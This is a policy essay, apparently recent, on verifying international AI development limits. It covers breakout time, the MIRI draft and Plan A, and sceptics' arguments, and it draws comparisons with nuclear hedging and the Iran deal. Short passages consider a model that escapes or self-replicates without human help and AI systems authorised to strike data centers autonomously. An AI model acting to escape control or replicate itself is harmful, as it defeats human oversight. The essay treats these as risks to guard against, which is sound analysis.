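Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Governments would also need to trust AI with weapons before they had finished learning how to make it trustworthy.

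There is little evidence on how real governments would behave. Kokotajlo's team has run about ten tabletop exercises based on Plan A, and they went much better on average than the team's other war games. But the organizers told players at the start that the US and China already wanted a deal, and no exercise can reproduce the prospect of losing most of an economy.

### Freezing the hardware first

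Forethought's preferred alternative, the ban on new chips and factories, makes the threat less necessary. If that deal failed, developers would have better algorithms but would still need time to build data centers, whereas under Plan A the data centers would already exist. Kokotajlo called the alternative "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with it.

The disadvantage is that developers would reach unfamiliar designs such as neuralese with less capable AI to help make them safe. Davidson replies that developers will have to make these designs safe eventually, and would rather they did so without an overhang. Developers could limit how much leaks help secret programs by favoring methods that are useful only on very large clusters, or by designing software that runs badly on anyone else's chips.

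A hardware freeze alone would not preserve breakout time, though. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, ten years of algorithmic progress would cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000. That factor is larger than Plan A's entire growth in computing power, although better algorithms don't speed up research in quite the same way as extra chips. If regulators could hold algorithmic progress to a fifth of that pace, the ten-year factor would be about nine.

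## The case that restraint cannot last

Supporters of the MIRI draft and of Plan A assume that governments could keep an agreement going for a decade or more. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. Some think an AI agreement could never bind a rival, because AI isn't something inspectors can count. Others think the limits would hold for some years and then fail as methods improved and chips spread.

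### Counting the wrong thing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the first argument bluntly. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia defense think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Arms control depends on counting objects, such as missiles, and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it: computing power, chip factories, talent and electricity. The same model could draft a contract, a scam email and a protein design in one day, and an inspector would see the same chips in the same building throughout. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the essay and that they edited it.)

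They also think a pause would mainly help China. American companies would obey the limits because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies ignore them. China is behind in both models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it kept working.

Dodge and Hochberg draw their historical evidence from the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted Germany's armed forces after the First World War, and from arms control with the Soviet Union. The other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to stop it, even after Hitler took power. They say the Soviet Union often broke its agreements, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. The side that cheated also kept learning about the restricted weapons after the side that complied had stopped.

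That last point applies well to AI, where much progress comes from experiments. Versailles is weaker support for the category-error argument, because inspection wasn't what failed. It is more relevant to Davidson's worry that nobody would order a strike on a cheater's data centers.

Dodge and Hochberg would rely instead on export controls, which have the advantage of not needing China's consent. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access, software and talent, and they cite estimates that the Western advantage in such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. But if officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could presumably track them for a treaty too. Dodge and Hochberg also admit that the present controls leak, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American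 chips through cloud services.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more careful version of the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that whether arms control can work for a technology with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily inspectors can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Governments have regulated nuclear and chemical technology despite its civilian uses. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, so letting them in is fairly safe.

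Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look alike, and checking them closely could expose algorithms, training data and military plans. As a fallback, their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. That might make weapons easier to monitor, but it would not lengthen anyone's breakout time.

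Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, but this matters less for the agreements proposed so far. The MIRI draft would limit training regardless of its purpose, so inspectors would need to know how large a training run was and whether it used approved methods. They would still need access to data centers that might also be used for intelligence work, so inspections could expose secrets.

### Whom a pause would help

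Sceptics disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg say it strongly prefers international arms control on AI, because it intends to cheat. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, says it distrusts arms control altogether. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When the United States and China held a dialogue on AI safety in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

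Recent events fit McGuire's account better. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, and nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed a statement asking for the tools to pace it. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the leaders' calls as "fearmongering". They attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and think the position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behavior in their own models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

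A pause that both sides observed would preserve the leader's advantage. It would help the country behind only if that country cheated or used the time to copy what the leader already knew. The claim that a pause favors China therefore depends on how much progress China could make in secret or by copying. President Trump nevertheless treats AI leadership as a contest with China and has rejected a slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

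McGuire writes that an agreement now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. But tighter export controls could widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. China might then see American AI as a serious threat, negotiate in earnest, and comply for fear that the United States would catch it cheating. The same controls would lengthen China's breakout time but not America's, and China would have to accept that difference or negotiate to remove it.

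### Restraint that wears away

The best support for the second argument comes from Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who wants restraint to work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that became alarmed about AI in some future year would still be able to stop it. Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would make rules like those in the MIRI draft much harder, or impossible, to enforce. The table lists them in Barnett's four groups, with Barnett's view of how hard each would be to reverse.

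| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Parties defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithmic progress continues; new kinds of AI need far less training, or gain ability by running longer |
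| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive and spread without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; leaders won't enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

These developments reinforce each other. Barnett judges that eight of them could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes models that could substantially help build a dangerous successor, or could be modified to do so.

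Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but a few chips can run the finished model. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because even a government that destroyed every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

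Even without such a model, algorithmic progress would weaken the limits. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold, the figure cited alongside the MIRI draft, to 60-fold. A job that now needs 100,000 chips would need only 16 after about eight years at the lowest rate, or after a little more than two years at the highest.

Barnett thinks governments can still counter much of the hardware problem. They could require that new chips work only after verifying their location, steer small buyers toward renting chips in large data centers, and keep chip-making equipment in a few countries. They could also pay for better monitoring devices. These would have to withstand tampering by a state, and so far only prototypes exist. Parties that didn't trust the devices could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but those parties would lose the chips' lawful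 uses.

Everything in the table's last column concerns software, which governments can't reliably recall. If an autonomous model escaped, the remedies would be extreme. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and warns that even these measures might fail.

The political ratings are more optimistic. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers to be willing to punish others. But in Davidson's calculation about Plan A, China would lose relative power by punishing the United States, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. All the ratings are one researcher's judgments, and the political ones are probably the least reliable.

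Barnett also admits that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model can start building dangerous successors. Governments might learn that they had passed such a point only afterwards, so Barnett wants them to prepare now. A sceptic could agree and still expect governments to wait. Garekar judged in September 2026 that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

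Some critics think the opportunity for restraint has already passed. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) points out that Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. This is good evidence that AI hacking tools have spread, but it doesn't show that the same hackers could build a much stronger model.

### How much doubt governments accept

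Supporters of an agreement reply that no arms treaty has been perfectly verifiable. Their best example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven.

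Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections reflected each government's judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical finding. American officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, recalled suggesting eight to ten inspections in informal talks without an interpreter, while the Soviet side said it had heard two to four.

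In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the offer of inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, he now favored a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water because it would avoid the inspection issue. The three governments signed a treaty banning those tests in August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States was already preparing more underground tests.

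This history is evidence against the claim that an agreement is worthless unless inspectors can detect every violation. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the later START treaties despite deep distrust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that an AI pact could rely on agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

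But the 1963 treaty left out the tests that were hardest to verify. An AI agreement modeled on it might cover huge training runs in known data centers and leave out research, small clusters and secret military sites. Much of the erosion Barnett describes would come from what was left out. Failures of detection may also do more harm with AI. A few missed underground tests would probably not have changed the nuclear balance, but one missed training run could produce a model that speeds up all later work.

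Daley is cautious about the comparison as well. Monitoring that reveals more about compliance can also reveal more about a rival's laboratories, so governments restrict access. The restrictions leave doubts, which opponents at home use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Daley suggests designing monitors that give inspectors only the answer they need, and letting the inspected country check what the monitors collected. Whether such monitors would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

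Daley's example is also more modest than a halt, since the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but continue development. Even this arrangement assumes that both countries value warning. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give any. Accepting more doubt may make an agreement possible, but it doesn't slow the improvements that weaken a limit on chips.

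### Where the three views part

Supporters of dismantling, supporters of Plan A and sceptics disagree largely about six questions of fact.

- How quickly could data centers that lawfully serve customers switch to forbidden training? Plan A accepts this risk, Krueger would not, and Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspectors could police the chips' use at all.
- How fast do better methods and copied model weights undermine limits on chips? If progress is near the top of Barnett's range, neither the research limits that Scher and colleagues propose nor Plan A's regulators would have long to work.
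- Do researchers lose their skills when they stop, and could a government recruit enough of them secretly? Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice top researchers disappearing into a secret program. Dodge and Hochberg list talent among the things no treaty can cap.
- How large a secret program could a party hide, and how much would it achieve? The answer matters most to supporters of dismantling, since a hidden program would then have few rivals.
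- How far behind are the countries and companies outside the agreement? Open-weight models and smuggled chips could shorten the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimated.
- Would the other parties detect a breakout, decide what to do and act within the response window? Both plans depend on it, and sceptics point to Versailles, where governments had years of warning and did not act.

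## What nuclear hedging and the Iran deal showed

About thirty countries have run a plant that could make bomb material, but only ten have built a bomb. Their history is the best available evidence on whether restraint can last while the capability remains. Japan, which has enough plutonium for a large arsenal, has refrained from building one for more than half a century. In 2015, Iran accepted a deal designed around breakout time, and the United States left it less than three years later.

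### Who hedges, and why

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2016) identifies four strategies governments use to pursue nuclear weapons: hedging, an open sprint, a hidden program and a program sheltered by a great power. Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedgers into three types, which NDU Press (2024) describes in a review.

- Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, face no pressing threat. They build reactors and research facilities that would shorten a later weapons program, and go no further.
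- Insurance hedgers face serious threats but have a defense treaty with a nuclear power. They keep the option of a bomb in case their protector abandons them.
- Hard hedgers have no such treaty, and their politicians cannot agree on whether they want a bomb. They may still put many parts of a weapons program in place.

Japan is an insurance hedger. It has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory. That would be enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each, although plutonium from power reactors is awkward to use in weapons. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended keeping the technical and economic potential to make nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang observes that whenever Japan's surroundings became more dangerous, its leaders hinted that it might build nuclear weapons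 and the United States repeated its promise to protect it. The review adds that Japan's politicians might not have agreed to build a bomb anyway.

Narang classes Sweden as a hard hedger. Its defense research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and the country built heavy-water reactors that could have supplied plutonium. The governing Social Democrats were split, so from the late 1950s the government put off a decision and paid for research that kept the option open. Opposition inside the party grew, the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons, and cheap American reactor fuel came with a ban on military use. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining work by 1972. Forty years later it still had about three kilograms of plutonium, which it shipped to the United States.

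The types are not clear-cut. Sweden was officially neutral but secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war, and *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) discusses it among "loose allies". In both countries, though, restraint depended on nontechnical factors, an ally's promise in one and a party quarrel in the other.

Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could protect it from the other's AI. If they hedged under an AI agreement, they would resemble Sweden more than Japan, but without Sweden's chance of help from a superpower. Smaller countries could be insurance hedgers if the United States or China promised to share the benefits of AI with them and protect them from its misuse.

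### Does latency make a country safer?

Two cases cannot show whether hedging usually benefits a country, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of all known plants built between 1939 and 2012 to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. One version has 253 entries, covering small laboratories as well as industrial plants, and records details such as each plant's size and method.

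Using these data, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries with latent capability were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Eric Brewer reports this finding in his survey of the field, *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Brewer formerly led American intelligence work on Iran's nuclear program and now works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Their prediction that Iran's latent capability was more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them has held up well.

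In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe, whose doubts about AI arms control came up earlier, examines why some countries won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build a bomb while many others failed. He thinks the amount of latency matters, because a country has to convince the other side both that it can build a bomb and that it won't if it gets what it wants. The threat isn't believable if the country has little capability, and the promise isn't believable if it has nearly finished a bomb. Volpe therefore expects bargaining to work best in between, around the point where a country becomes able to produce bomb material.

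Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, tries to explain when latency deters an attack. Its theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways latency could do this. A country might threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or to build one and use it against the attacker later. The attacker might also be unsure whether the country already has one. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) lists the conditions for success as the means to make bomb material, high stakes, and an ability to reassure others that no weapons program is under way. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, Japan and the Netherlands meet these conditions best.

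These findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A country might face fewer military disputes and more sanctions at the same time. A program's openness may matter too. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used data on diplomatic events and found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with small, openly declared plants. The pattern reversed when countries tried to keep their plants secret.

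It is also hard to tell whether latency caused any of these outcomes, since governments don't build enrichment plants at random. Some build them because they expect an attack, and several of the countries with the most latent capability are American allies that few others would dare to attack anyway.

An invented example shows how this could produce opposite results from the same history. Suppose twenty countries have such plants and ten of them are American allies. None of the allies is attacked, but five of the other ten are. Among countries without plants, few of which have American protection, 30% are attacked. A researcher who compares all the countries finds that latency is associated with a lower risk of attack (25% against 30%), while one who leaves out the allies finds that it is associated with a much higher risk (50%).

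Nuclear capability is also hard to measure, because a list of plants reveals little about the skills of the people who work in them. In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2018) treat nuclear proficiency as not directly observable and estimate it from several indicators. Their method lets researchers account for measurement error, but the problem of why countries sought the capability remains. I would put more weight on the reasoning about threats and promises than on any single statistical result.

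Similar studies of AI would have even less evidence to draw on, because no country has yet held back a frontier AI capability under an agreement.

### How the Iran deal reached a year

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran relief from economic sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly half were running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to lengthen that to a year.

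The deal controlled breakout time mainly through three limits. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It could not enrich above 3.67%, and it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) states that these restrictions were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Other provisions blocked the plutonium route to a weapon, mainly by requiring Iran to redesign a reactor.

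The formula for breakout time shows how the limits combined. The table assumes each old centrifuge does about 0.9 separative work units a year and that Iran needs one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90%.

| Case | Centrifuges running | Starting material | Work left | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 10,000 | ample stock at about 3.67% | 1,500 units | 2 months |
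| Fewer centrifuges only | 5,060 | ample stock at about 3.67% | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Smaller stock only | 10,000 | 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 4,400 units | 6 months |
| All three limits | 5,060 | 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 4,400 units | 12 months |
| No limit on enrichment level | 5,060 | 300 kg at 20% | 300 units | 3 weeks |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles breakout time. Shrinking the stock roughly triples the work, because 300 kilograms of the gas at 3.67% contains only about 7 of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that Iran would need. Iran would have to get the rest from natural uranium. Together the two limits multiply breakout time by about six.

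The last row shows that without the cap on enrichment level, Iran could have obeyed the other two limits and still been three weeks from a bomb's worth of material. The same 300 kilograms enriched to 20% would contain about 40 kilograms of uranium-235.

The table leaves out the time Iran would have needed to rearrange its centrifuges, which would lengthen the estimates. It also leaves out the thousands of centrifuges Iran had to put into storage, which could shorten the estimates if Iran reinstalled them quickly. More seriously, it leaves out the possibility of a secret plant. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones. The deal relied on extra inspections and foreign intelligence to address that possibility.

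An AI agreement could combine limits on chips and on stored weights in the same way, but nobody yet has the figures to fill in such a table for superintelligence.

### A bomb's worth of uranium isn't a bomb

The negotiators' one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. When the talks ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need about a year to make the rest of the weapon, and assumed that it could do this while enriching.

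If Iran needed a year for the rest of the weapon anyway, raising the time for the uranium from two or three months to a year hardly changed the estimated time to a bomb. Later estimates grew further apart, as the table shows. The estimates come from the Congressional Research Service, except for the weapon estimates in the last two rows, which come from Aaj TV's *US intelligence* (2026), a report based on sources familiar with the assessments.

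| Date | Material for one bomb | Finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 deal | at least a year | about a year |
| Spring 2022 | as little as a week | about a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | probably less than a week | 3 to 6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | no public estimate | 9 months to a year |

Experts also disagreed. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Iran would need only "several months" to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain how he had reached that estimate.

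Negotiators still had good reason to concentrate on uranium. Enrichment plants are large, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out, whereas engineers could design a bomb and test its explosives in small, undeclared workshops. If Iran moved a bomb's worth of uranium out of a monitored plant, the other parties might never find it, and the months Iran still needed to build a weapon would help them only if they knew where to look. Their best chance to intervene would therefore come before the uranium left the plant.

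In AI, the time needed for a training run is the easiest part to estimate. Developers usually spend weeks or months testing and improving a model before selling it, but a government in a hurry could skip much of that and use the model for research straight away. It would therefore be unwise to count on a delay after training close to the year that Iran supposedly needed after it had the uranium.

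### How a year became a week

The deal broke down for political reasons while the one-year margin was still in place. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on May 8, 2018. Until then, inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. According to the Associated Press' *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, Trump called the deal the "worst deal ever" and promised better terms that would also cover Iran's missiles and its support for regional militias. Talks on those terms did not take place in his first term.

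Exactly a year later, Iran announced it would begin backing away from the deal. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that some Iranian activities exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. That April, an attack, probably by Israel, damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Five days later Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

Uranium enriched to 60% needs very little more work to reach weapons grade. Enriching enough of it to 90% for one bomb takes about 60 separative work units, around 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have done this in about five days. By March 2022 American officials put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. Less than three years earlier, it had been a year.

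Iran shortened its breakout time in steps, mostly in public, instead of making the year-long race for a bomb that the breakout calculation assumes. The other parties had years of warning, but no single step persuaded them to go to war. President Joe Biden's government began talks on restoring the deal in April 2021, but the talks failed.

The year of margin was still useful because it kept the collapse of the deal from immediately producing a crisis and left time for diplomacy, which the parties then failed to use. But it could not prevent the United States from leaving or ensure that the others agreed on a response. The margin would also have been temporary, since the main limits were due to start expiring in January 2026.

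An AI agreement could fail in the same way after an election or a change of leader. The consequences might come faster, because the country that leaves would probably have been restraining its own developers. When the United States left the Iran deal, it restored sanctions but gained no new nuclear capability. If it left an AI treaty, its companies could immediately resume work on stronger models, and China would have to decide whether to follow. To guard against this, the MIRI draft requires a country to disable its chips before leaving.

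### What Iran learned, it kept

A return to the old limits would not have restored the old breakout time. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that the new breakout time would have been less than a year, because Iran had gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. Even if Iran had surrendered uranium and dismantled machines, its engineers would still have known how to build and run better ones.

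The permitted centrifuges did about 4,600 units of enrichment work a year. If Iran secretly stored or quickly built a thousand newer machines that each did five units a year, it would roughly double its capacity and cut a one-year breakout to about six months, even though the text of the deal and the stockpile would be the same as in 2015.

David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told reporters that knowledge can't be bombed but practical know-how "certainly can be destroyed", referring to Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. The Pilat report, *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, likewise counts tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing the work, as part of latent capability.

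For an AI agreement, this means that punishing a violation may not reverse it. If inspectors caught a company that had been training a forbidden model for six months, they could order it to delete the weights and pay a fine, but its researchers would still know which methods had worked. The agreement might then need tighter limits on chips for everyone, or at least for that country, to get back the margin it had before.

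### The hedge that brought an attack

By 2023 Iran was a hard hedger in Narang's sense. It could make weapons-grade uranium, had done theoretical work on weapons and had suitable missiles, and its politicians openly debated whether to build a bomb. Brewer treats the fighting in the Middle East from October 2023 as a test of whether that capability would protect Iran.

At first, hedging seemed to help Iran. The United States declined to support a formal rebuke of Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its program. In April 2024, after Iran had fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded by striking only air defenses near one of the sites.

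Then Iran's other defenses collapsed. Israel killed most of the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and in October 2024 it destroyed Iran's best air-defense systems. Iranian officials talked less about building a bomb. Meanwhile, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian research that would be useful for a weapon, and Iran reportedly began exploring a crude device that it could finish sooner. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack.

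Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The advancing program worried Iran's enemies more, and Iran became easier to attack as its other defenses weakened. Its enemies also had good intelligence, so they could expect to notice a dash for a bomb in time to stop it. Brewer adds that American opposition to an attack had probably held Israel back in 2024, and that Trump's willingness to allow one was crucial in 2025.

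This is a problem for Fuhrmann's theory, because Brewer judges that Iran met the theory's conditions for successful deterrence. A defender could answer that Iran had failed to reassure anyone. American and Israeli intelligence both thought that Iran's supreme leader had not approved a bomb, but Iran was by then so close to being able to build one that this may not have mattered much to Israel. But the theory isn't much use for predicting an attack if observers can judge only afterward whether a country was reassuring enough.

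The same problem could arise with AI, since a lawful buildup of chips looks much like preparation for a breakout. A rival that expected breakout to take only weeks would have a strong reason to attack before it was sure what the buildup was for.

### After the strikes

The June 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes did not eliminate Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

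Inspectors lost track of this material. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms might be at Isfahan, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move them without heavy equipment if it could reach them.

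A second, larger American and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026. It focused mainly on Iran's leadership and conventional forces, and in May American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. American officials said the draft also required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

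Those commitments have not brought the inspectors back to the bombed sites. In November, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they would have to wait until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. Whether the war has ended is also in dispute. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the June memorandum ended it, while Iran says it cannot allow normal monitoring under the threat of further attacks.

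One particular worry is an enrichment plant that Iran declared to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when Israel began bombing. In a November 2026 report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. It also reported regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to store much of its enriched uranium. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and there is no verified evidence that it has moved toward a bomb.

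Diplomacy has been erratic. On November 9, Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026), though it could still dilute the material at home. Three days later, Trump said the United States didn't need a deal. The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reported that by Thanksgiving he was saying Iran still had a chance to reach one, and that he named a deeply buried site near Natanz as a target if it did not.

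Some Iranians have concluded that hedging was a mistake. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defense minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. Other governments deciding how long to stay just short of a weapon may have reached the same conclusion.

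Both the MIRI draft and Plan A would allow the parties to destroy a violator's equipment as a last resort. The June 2025 strikes on Iran added about six months to the estimated time Iran would need to build a weapon, but they also caused inspectors to lose access to the most important sites. Copied AI model weights would be even easier to hide than cylinders of uranium. An attack on data centers might therefore lengthen breakout time but make it harder for the attacker to estimate.

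## Turning inference and cloud chips to forbidden training

Iran used the same kinds of centrifuge to make reactor fuel and to enrich uranium almost to weapons grade, and most AI chips can similarly be used for both inference and training. If an agreement halts training but leaves the chips in service, breakout time depends partly on how quickly their owners could switch them to training.

A leading AI company that had prepared for the switch could probably finish a large training run within weeks. Most of the measures that would slow the company down have to be in place beforehand, and few are ready.

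### What training needs that inference does not

A data center runs a finished model by loading its weights onto a group of chips, often a single rack. Each group handles its own users' requests and needs to exchange little data with the others. Text takes up little space, so a rack serving a chatbot may send and receive only a few megabytes a second.

In training, each group works through a different share of the examples and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then combine their results, update the weights and begin the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of changes takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, and the groups may have to exchange a new set about every ten seconds. Data centers therefore usually have a second, faster network between racks.

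Training also takes more memory than inference. With common settings, it needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store the latest gradients and running averages of earlier ones as well as the weights. Inference needs one or two bytes per weight. A trillion-weight model therefore needs about 16 terabytes for training and one or two for inference, plus the working memory that both require.

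In a large training run, thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. If one chip fails, the others may have to stop and resume from the last saved copy of the model, whereas a failed chip in a chatbot service inconveniences only a few users.

None of this requires a different chip. An owner whose racks already have the fast network mainly has to change the software. An owner who built a cheaper site only for inference would have to add cables and switches, and might have to spread the model over more chips to get enough memory.

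### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning and coding. The model tries a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. Software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is ordinary inference and can take most of the computing power.

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes a trillion tokens (word fragments) of attempted solutions, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two FLOP per weight and training on one takes six. Inference would then need 2×10^23 FLOP and training 6×10^22, so inference would account for 77% of the total. Its share of the chips' time would be even larger, because chips usually run further below their top speed during inference than during training.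 If they reached 10% of top speed during inference and 40% during training, inference would take up 93% of the time.

The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Such a run would exceed the cap if inspectors counted the compute used to generate the attempts, but not if they counted only the compute used to learn from them. Counting the attempts creates another difficulty, because a company might later decide to train on text it originally produced for customers.

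An inspector who sees chips generating text cannot tell from that alone whether the text is for a customer or a training program. Learning from the text takes far fewer chips than generating it, which makes even a modest number of undeclared chips more useful.

### What the chips do now

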